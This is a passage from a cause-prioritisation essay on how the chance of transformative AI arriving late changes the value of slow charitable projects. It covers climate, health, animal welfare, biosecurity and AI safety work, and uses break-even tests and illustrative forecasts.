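The fraction r can be greater than 1, because AI can make a benefit more valuable. Cutting carbon emissions may be one case. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. They compared the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, in three futures where governments do little to cut emissions.

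| Future | Damage per tonne in 2050 | Damage per tonne in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $166 | $492 |
| AI with a modest effect, like earlier information technology | $126 | $376 |
| AI with an effect like the Industrial Revolution | $425 | $4,107 |

Modest AI lowers the damage because it helps people adapt, for example through better flood warnings. In the third future, growth in income per person reaches 4.1% a year by 2100, compared with 1.8% without AI. The extra production causes more warming than better adaptation can offset.

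Preventing a tonne of emissions in 2050 is therefore about 2.6 times as valuable in dollars in the third future as without AI. If r were 2.6 for the slow grant, the grant would be worth 2.2 times its naive value. Late-arrival worlds would supply only 11% of that value, so the main reason to fund the grant would be the possibility that AI arrives early.

There are several reasons not to use 2.6 directly. AI would have made people richer, so each dollar of damage would matter less to them. The effect also depends on policy. If governments set the best possible carbon price, Industrial Revolution-like AI lowers the damage per tonne in the near term and raises it only later.

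The biggest disagreement is probably about what AI can invent. Ye and colleagues calculate that AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 90% to cancel out its extra emissions in the fast-growth future. They think a cut that large is probably unrealistic. Someone who expects superintelligence might think it would soon make clean energy and carbon removal very cheap. In that case r would be close to zero, and most of the value of the same work on emissions would come from worlds where AI arrives late.

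Saving a life could also become more valuable. Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today could plausibly live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, and that the extra life could be much better than the life they risk losing. If so, a child saved by a malaria net in 2027 has more to gain from early AI than late AI. A commenter on the GiveWell post made a similar point and suggested discounting life-saving work only for the chance of extinction or global catastrophe.

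Let q be the chance that AI's arrival goes well enough for the people concerned to survive, and let g be how many times as valuable the benefit then becomes. If the benefit is lost whenever AI goes badly, r = q × g.

| Kind of benefit | q | g | r | Naive value kept | Share from late-arrival worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of life that becomes twice as valuable | 70% | 2 | 1.4 | 130% | 16% |
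| The same, with AI more likely to go badly | 40% | 2 | 0.8 | 85% | 23% |
| Extra income that AI makes nearly worthless | 70% | 0.1 | 0.07 | 30% | 58% |

The values of q and g are invented, and the timeline is the same in every row. Two charities in the same village could therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on AI arriving late. The commenter on the GiveWell post also thought income gains would probably lose value if AI made their recipients richer.

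### When AI makes the problem cheap to solve

Other benefits shrink because AI could solve the problem later at much lower cost. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), safe transformative AI could make the world much richer and reduce the need for global health funding. This gave Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a secondary reason to spend a fixed budget sooner. Its main reason was that it expected much more money to be available in future, both from its partner foundation, Good Ventures, and from other donors.

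Projects in the same field can have very different values of r. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for work on global health in an era of transformative AI, describes a future in which AI compresses decades of biological progress into a few years. Clinical trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing could then become the slowest steps. A programme that searches for new drugs would lose most of its value in that future, while one that prepares poor countries to test and approve drugs might gain value because there would be many more of them.

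For poverty, it is unclear whether r should be above or below 1. Explosive growth could make it technically possible to end global poverty quickly, and if that happened, a project that raises incomes in 2045 would add little after AI arrives. But the gains might not reach the poor, and AI could also take over the call-centre and software work that poorer countries now sell abroad. People might then need the project more than before.

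Donors can also respond by changing when they spend. MichaelDickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes that money stops mattering at the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, and that a donor would like to give equal amounts each year until then. If the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten, the donor spreads half the money over five years and half over ten, giving 15% of the total each year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

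Adding a long tail changes this plan less than one might expect. Suppose the two dates have a 40% chance each and there is a 20% chance that the singularity is 40 years away. The donor then gives 12.5% a year for five years, 4.5% a year for the next five, and 0.5% a year for the last thirty, leaving only 15% of the money for the years after the first decade. In the full model, where the median is seven years away, the donor gives around 20% at first with either a thinner or a fatter tail.

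The model leaves out investment returns, and one reader thought these could be very large for AI stocks. High returns would strengthen the case for waiting, but only in worlds where the singularity had not yet made the money useless.

### Are late-arrival worlds worth more or less?

The calculations so far treat a year of healthy life as equally valuable in every world. This assumption suits a health programme, but not work meant to influence how AI's arrival goes, because the value of that work also depends on what kind of future it helps protect.

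Forethought's note on short timelines roughly estimates how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover and fully automated AI research arrived by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. By these estimates, the 2035 future would be 30 to 50% more valuable than the 2027 one and 55 to 90% more valuable than the 2045 one. Early arrival raises the risk that a few people gain extreme power, while late arrival gives authoritarian governments, especially China's, more time to catch up.

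Together, these ranges make the 2045 future worth about 0.7 to 1.0 times as much as the 2027 one. If benefits in late-arrival worlds counted 0.75 times as much as benefits in other worlds, the late share in the main example would fall only from 70% to 64%. Forethought's latest date is 2045, so extrapolating to 2060 or 2090 would be risky.

The value of the future is only part of leverage. According to the same note, a researcher who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrived in 2035 would have more leverage on short timelines only if they could reduce it by more than 1.5 points if AI arrived in 2027. Researchers who can start immediately may be able to do that, but funders may have more leverage on longer timelines because new organisations need time to grow. Work that improves the future in ways other than reducing takeover risk probably has the most leverage if AI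 takes more than ten years to arrive.

Ord also thinks that AI safety work is more valuable while few people are doing it, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. In those cases, judging a slow AI safety project by S(t) alone would leave out the strongest reason to choose something quicker.

### Which inputs are guesses?

Evidence for the benefits b(t) is usually best for the first few years, which a trial may have covered. Estimates of benefits decades later would be extrapolations even without AI. The survival probabilities S(t) come from forecasts that disagree widely, and they include worlds where a catastrophe has ended AI development and left nobody for the project to help.

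The fraction r is the weakest input because hardly anyone has tried to estimate it for particular causes. Coefficient Giving would like to fund research on how cost-effectiveness estimates should change under transformative AI. The value of r can matter more than the tail. In the main example, halving S(2050) from 20% to 10%, with the matching changes in the other decades, lowers the grant's value by 68 units, while raising r from zero to 0.1 would add 75.

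A funder can partly avoid guessing r by working out how high it must be to favor the slow grant. The slow grant is worth 250 + 750r and the quick grant is worth 364 + 36r, so if r is the same for both, the slow grant is better when r is above about 0.16. The funder then has to judge only whether more than about a sixth of the benefit would survive AI's arrival, which is easier than choosing an exact figure.

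## Does the tail change which causes come out ahead?

The chance that transformative AI arrives late changes the ranking of some slow causes, mainly those whose benefits begin after about 2040 and stop when it arrives. It makes little difference to bed nets. It may also make little difference to climate work, because AI could make cutting emissions more valuable. Its effect on the ranking of AI safety work depends heavily on how much more an extra researcher could achieve if AI comes soon, and that difference may be large.

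### The break-even test

The forty-year health programme in the previous section keeps 25% of its naive value, so its naive value must be four times that of an immediate alternative that keeps all of its value for the two to come out equal. If the alternative also loses value, the required multiple is the share it keeps divided by the share the programme keeps. Against a quick grant that keeps 91%, the multiple is 3.6.

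A planner who ignores late arrival would think the programme keeps only 9.4% of its value, and would choose it only if it looked almost 11 times as good as an immediate alternative. Counting the tail lowers that threshold to 4, so the tail changes the decision only if the programme looks between 4 and 11 times as good.

The table applies the same test to other kinds of work, using the invented forecast with a 20% chance of late arrival. The benefits of this work are equal in each year shown and stop when AI arrives, while the alternative's benefits come immediately.

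| Kind of work | Years of benefit | Value kept | Multiple needed | Multiple needed if the planner ignores late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humane slaughter equipment | 2027–2031 | 78% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Company pledge to buy cage-free eggs | 2030–2039 | 48% | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Animal welfare law | 2031–2050 | 35% | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Forty-year health programme | 2031–2070 | 25% | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Schooling that raises adult earnings | 2041–2070 | 18% | 5.5 | 48 |
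| Research first used after 2050 | 2051–2070 | 15% | 6.7 | No multiple is enough |

The tail hardly affects the result in the first row but almost entirely determines it in the last two. In the Forethought essay, Ord writes that it is not unusual for someone's best option to be several times better than the second best. Multiples of two to five should therefore come up fairly often, but a multiple of 48 is hard to believe.

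The results also depend on the benefits stopping when AI arrives. If half of each year's benefit continued after that, the health programme would need to look 1.6 times as good with the tail and 1.8 times as good without it, so including the tail would change very few decisions.

A cause that passes the break-even test may still not be the best one. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, argues that AI undermines some projects in other fields and leaves others intact. One reader replied that this hardly matters if AI is so important that work on it outweighs everything else. The researchers doubted that it always does, and suggested that some very large projects on factory farming or climate change might compete. The break-even test is enough for a donor choosing among health charities, but choosing among all causes also requires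 an estimate of how much good AI safety work does.

*Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* takes a stricter view, arguing that projects which aren't robust to AI transforming the world are unlikely to be the best use of resources. The table suggests that this is too strict, because an animal welfare law that became useless the day transformative AI arrived would still be the better choice if it looked four times as good as the alternative.

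### Bed nets, vaccines and farm animals

A bed net lasts about three years. One reader of the Rethink Priorities piece concluded that AI should affect a donor's willingness to buy nets only if AI will undermine the nets within about four years. In the discussion *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation wrote that AGI timelines don't matter to their daily work making net distributions more efficient. Measles vaccination produces its benefits about as quickly, because most of the deaths it prevents would occur in early childhood.

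The people saved by nets and vaccines live much longer than the nets last, so the full value of saving them depends on AI. Suppose a child has a 70% chance of surviving AI's arrival, and life afterwards is as good as before. If we count the child's years from 2031 to 2070, the donation keeps 78% of its value on the full forecast and 73% if the planner ignores late arrival. In this case, the chance that AI goes well matters far more than when it arrives.

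Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* says that traditional health programmes remain an important way to help people in poorer countries, and advises funders to pay for local delivery systems alongside AI tools. Programmes that aim to raise incomes look weaker. *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health?* argues that anyone who expects AI to go well should be much less excited about deworming, because very fast growth would make the extra income less important.

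In *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, Hazo finds that some projects help farm animals much sooner than others. Equipment that stuns animals before slaughter helps as soon as a plant installs it. A cage-free pledge can take years, because farmers may have to build or convert barns. Persuading people to eat less beef may not help any cattle for 18 to 22 months, because farmers are already raising the cattle that will be slaughtered in that time. New laws and cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, take even longer.

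These speeds can change. Hazo thought it would take years to supply more slow-growing chickens, because breeders have to build up several generations of parent birds. A reader who works on corporate campaigns replied that it now takes one or two years, because breeders had already expanded their flocks.

*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* recommends setting aside speculative work on laws and institutions in favour of tactics such as helping producers make immediate changes. The advice is sound if the options are about equally good. But in the table, a law has to look only 1.4 times as good as a cage-free pledge to match it, or 1.9 times if the planner ignores late arrival. A law that covers every farm in a country could easily be that much better, though campaigners would also have to consider that it might never pass.

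Advocates disagree about whether any reform would outlast AI. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that no plausible future has both transformative AI and factory farming. If so, a welfare law is worthless after AI arrives, so its value depends heavily on the tail.

Rethink Priorities' researchers are less sure, because AI might make cheap cultivated meat possible but could also make factory farms more profitable, and meat companies would use it to defend their business. One reader thought AI could design better production methods and investors could build enough plants within a couple of years. The researchers agreed that building capacity was not the main obstacle, and worried more about laws and people refusing to switch. If they are right, AI arriving soon could make it more important to change attitudes to animals now, because those attitudes might influence what people ask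 AI to do.

### Schools, institutions, research and climate

Education is among the causes whose value depends most on the tail. Tristan Cook's *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* (2022) gives education and animal welfare laws as examples of slow work, and pain relief as an example of fast work. Cook modeled how a funder should divide money between the two. In one example, fast work does five times as much good as slow work in its first year but only a quarter as much over the long run, before allowing for AI. When Cook moved the median date for AGI from 2040 to 2030, the best plan included more spending on fast work. Cook warns that the model is only an illustration and is sensitive to its inputs.

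Cook's model also includes a chance that funders will get a year's warning of AGI and can then spend all their remaining money on fast work. That option makes slow spending less risky today, but only for money the funder hasn't yet spent, because money used to open a school in 2027 can't be redirected to pain relief in 2031.

The tail's effect on institutional reform is harder to judge. If a reform only makes a tax office more efficient, AI might soon do the same. But a reform that limits how much power one leader can take could matter much more once AI exists. Rethink Priorities' researchers point out that AI can help citizens deliberate and help dictators consolidate power, so human work may decide which effect is stronger. Reform can still be slow. Forethought notes that supporting candidates for junior political office makes more sense if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027, because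 politicians need time to reach more powerful posts.

If AI could make the same discovery, the value of basic research that first becomes useful after 2050 depends entirely on AI arriving late. The brain disease programme is an example. But medicine also requires getting treatments to patients. Effective treatments for HIV already exist, but Rethink Priorities' researchers write that political changes in the United States have eliminated funding and infrastructure for delivering them.

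A medical funder can therefore choose work that is useful on either timeline. Mousa, who wrote Coefficient Giving's call for proposals on global health and AI, lists clinical trial sites and regulatory capacity in poorer countries among investments that take a long time to build. Those sites can test drugs designed by AI if it arrives in 2035, or by people if it doesn't arrive until 2080. A funder who doubts every forecast, including their own, has a good reason to prefer the trial sites to the brain disease programme, unless the programme looks several times as good.

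Climate work pays off slowly because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, but early AI might not make that work obsolete. In Ye and colleagues' model, if governments do little to cut emissions, AI that affects the economy as the Industrial Revolution did adds 0.8°C of warming by 2100, for a total of 4.2°C. AI with a more modest effect adds 0.1°C.

Ye and colleagues also found that cutting emissions preserves more of AI's economic gains. Without stronger climate policy, the climate costs of Industrial Revolution-like AI cancel about a quarter of those gains, while the best carbon tax reduces that to about 1%. A donor who believes this has little reason to drop climate work just because AI is close. But a donor with the same timeline who expects superintelligence to make carbon removal cheap could reach the opposite conclusion.

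### Biosecurity and AI safety

The value of biosecurity depends less on long AI timelines than its slow projects suggest. A pandemic could come before AI transforms the world, and AI could make one more likely. Rethink Priorities' researchers say the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is currently knowing how. If AI removes that obstacle, controls on who can buy the ingredients become much more valuable. Systems for detecting pathogens and coordinating between countries might also help in an AI emergency.

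How soon a project produces results still matters. A rule for companies that sell synthetic DNA could help within a few years, while a new university department might not produce its first experts until 2036. One reader of the Rethink Priorities piece suggested keeping funding for nuclear and pandemic risks steady and moving money from slow poverty, animal and climate projects to AI. This seems a reasonable starting point, although it treats all the projects within a field alike.

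Slow AI safety work, such as founding a research field, helps only if the field matures before AI arrives and AI does eventually arrive. In the invented forecast, there is a 42% chance that AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, including an 8% chance that it arrives after 2100 or never. If that 8% all means "never", a field that matures at the end of 2036 has only a 34% chance of helping. A school or a hospital could still do good if AI never arrives, provided a catastrophe hasn't destroyed it.

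For a similar reason, the chance that superintelligence arrives very late adds little to the value of AI safety work done now. A reader of Ord's Forethought essay noted that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at the time gave a 10% chance of superintelligence arriving after 2195. Researchers in the 2180s would know far more about that AI than anyone working now. Founding a field today could still help them indirectly, but the effect would be very hard to predict.

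### Does work matter more if AI comes soon?

The break-even test weights each future by its probability. The main objection to this is that an extra year of AI safety work may achieve much more if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. Cotton-Barratt made this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), when most people thought early AI was unlikely.

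Cotton-Barratt assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 therefore helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra researcher-year helps ten times as much in the first case. If AI arrives in 2080, thousands of people may have worked on its safety by then, whereas only people working now can help if it arrives in 2032.

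Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away:

value of work on early AI / value of work on late AI = (p₁ / p₂) × (n₁ / n₂) × (R₂ / R₁)

Here 1 stands for early AI and 2 for late AI. The probability of each is p, n is how relevant today's work will be, and R is the total work people will have done by the time AI arrives. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated these values, and the medians gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Work on early AI was therefore about three times as valuable as work on late AI, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

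A second model assumed that work attracts more work. If someone makes a field 1% larger today and its growth rate stays the same, it will still be 1% larger in 2060 than it would otherwise have been. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption about returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so the small number of people working on early AI no longer gives it the same advantage. The result depends on the probabilities and on how much work people have already done on each problem. The medians gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which made work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI.

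The real answer probably lies between the models. The estimates varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total future work alone. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude better than the other, and that work on late AI was useful mainly because it attracted more people.

The probabilities have changed a lot since then. In this report's invented forecast, AI is about 4.7 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the 50 years after that. The LEAP experts expect AI later, but their forecast still gives a ratio of about 0.7, more than three times the 2015 median. If nothing else had changed, both models would now favour work on early AI under either forecast.

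But the amount of existing work has changed too. Suppose people have now done ten times as much work on early AI as on late AI. With the invented forecast, the second model gives 4.7 × 0.1 = 0.47, so starting a field for late AI would be about twice as valuable. This imbalance doesn't affect the first model in the same way, because later generations can still do most of the direct work on late AI.

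Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord, gave other reasons to expect more leverage if AI comes soon. It is easier to plan for a world that still looks like ours, and Greenblatt thinks early AI is more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce. Another reader of the essay saw a different kind of neglect. Many people research problems besides alignment (making AI pursue the aims its makers intend), but this reader had found almost no reports on how to solve those problems if AI comes soon.

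### The case for more leverage later

More time allows resources to grow. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, 100 researchers at the end of 2027 would become roughly 210 to 600 by the end of 2035 and 560 to 5,500 by the end of 2045. Communities can shrink or drift away from their original aims, so the upper figures are optimistic.

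Researchers would also have better ideas. They have studied some possible dangers, such as AI-assisted coups, in depth for only a few years. Another decade would let them discard plans that don't work and test others on more capable systems. Slower progress might also lengthen the period in which AI systems could do much of the safety research under human control. This would especially help funders, who could pay for thousands of AI systems to do research without recruiting and training people.

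But waiting has disadvantages. Governments and companies may eventually spend so much on safety that one more donor adds little. AI safety researchers now have influence through their close links with leading companies, and could lose it if governments take over AI development or the leading projects move to China.

Forethought tentatively concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI is 2 to 10 years away. Only its case for other ways of improving the future, mentioned in the previous section, favours later dates.

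Forethought's estimates stop at 2045, which weakens even that case for the right tail. Its researchers also wrote that a slightly different model could easily have reversed their ranking of timelines by how good the future would be. The argument for letting resources grow supports preparing for AI that arrives in the late 2030s and 2040s. Extending it to 2070 would require assuming that today's fields can keep growing, and keep their purpose, for another 25 years.

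### How a factor of five changes a ranking

Suppose a foundation can fund either tools that monitor current AI systems or a new research field. The tools are equally useful whenever AI arrives. The research field will often be too late to help much if AI arrives by 2050, but it will help a great deal if AI arrives later. The 2050 cutoff is invented for this example.

| Project | Benefit if AI arrives by 2050 (80% chance) | Benefit if it arrives later (20% chance) | Expected value, equal leverage | Expected value, early work counts five times |
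|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools | 10 | 10 | 10 | 42 |
| New research field | 5 | 60 | 16 | 32 |

If work does the same amount of good whenever AI arrives, the field ranks above the tools, and three quarters of the field's value comes from cases where AI arrives late. The ranking changes if work does more than 2.5 times as much good when AI arrives by 2050, so the tools rank higher if it does five times as much.

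A factor of five is plausible for some AI safety work. Cotton-Barratt's medians imply a factor of 15 for direct work (1.5 × 10) and 3 for work that helps a field grow. But a foundation should estimate the factor separately for each project, and shouldn't apply it if its estimate of the benefit already accounts for how few people work on the problem.

The factor also doesn't apply to bed nets, which don't protect five times as many children if AI arrives early. High leverage in early worlds is therefore a reason to prefer AI safety to global health, and fast AI safety work to slow, but it isn't a reason to prefer fast health programmes to slow ones.

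### Why a lower-ranked cause can still deserve money

The best projects in a cause usually get funded first, so each extra million dollars does less good. A foundation with a large budget may therefore do best by also funding a slow cause that ranks second. In the previous section, the quick health grant was worth 364 years of healthy life and the slow one 250. Suppose these were instead the gains from each doubling of total spending on quick and slow health work. The best split of all the money would then be proportional to the gains, with 59% for quick work and 41% for slow work.

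Other donors' spending can completely change the foundation's choice. If they already spend $40 million on quick work and $2 million on slow work, a foundation with $10 million should give all of it to slow work. Slow work would still have only $12 million of the $52 million total, or 23%. Similarly, some of the money in Cook's model goes to fast projects simply because the funder has already paid for the best slow ones.

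This argument doesn't apply to someone giving $1,000, which is too little to use up the best opportunities in any cause. That donor should give it all to whichever cause can do the most with the next $1,000. Being unsure when AI will arrive isn't enough to justify splitting it, because the expected values already include that uncertainty.

### Is this a bet on a tiny probability?

Some people distrust expected value because maximizing it can mean giving up a guaranteed benefit for a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous one. Nobody can reliably tell one in a billion from one in a trillion, yet confusing the two changes the expected value by a factor of a thousand.

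A 10 to 40% chance of late arrival is an ordinary probability, and the payoffs are ordinary too. Late arrival is four times as likely at the top of that range as at the bottom, and the forty-year health programme does about nine times as much good if AI arrives late as it does if AI arrives by 2050. Funding the programme because AI might arrive late is like digging a well because there is a 20% chance of drought.

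A slow project can still have poor odds for reasons unrelated to when AI arrives. If a campaign has a 5% chance of changing a law, and the law matters only if AI arrives after 2050, a 20% chance of late arrival gives the campaign a 1% chance of success. Political difficulty lowers the odds more than timing does, since the campaign would still have only a 5% chance if AI were certain to arrive late.

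A smaller tail makes the test much harder to pass. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts seem to leave only a 1 to 5% chance that AI arrives after 2050, assuming no deliberate slowdown. At 5%, research that is useful only after 2050, and only if AI has not arrived, would have to look at least 20 times as good as an immediate alternative. At 1%, it would have to look at least 100 times as good. Very few projects are that much better, so a donor who accepts those forecasts and expects no slowdown should usually choose a project that helps sooner.
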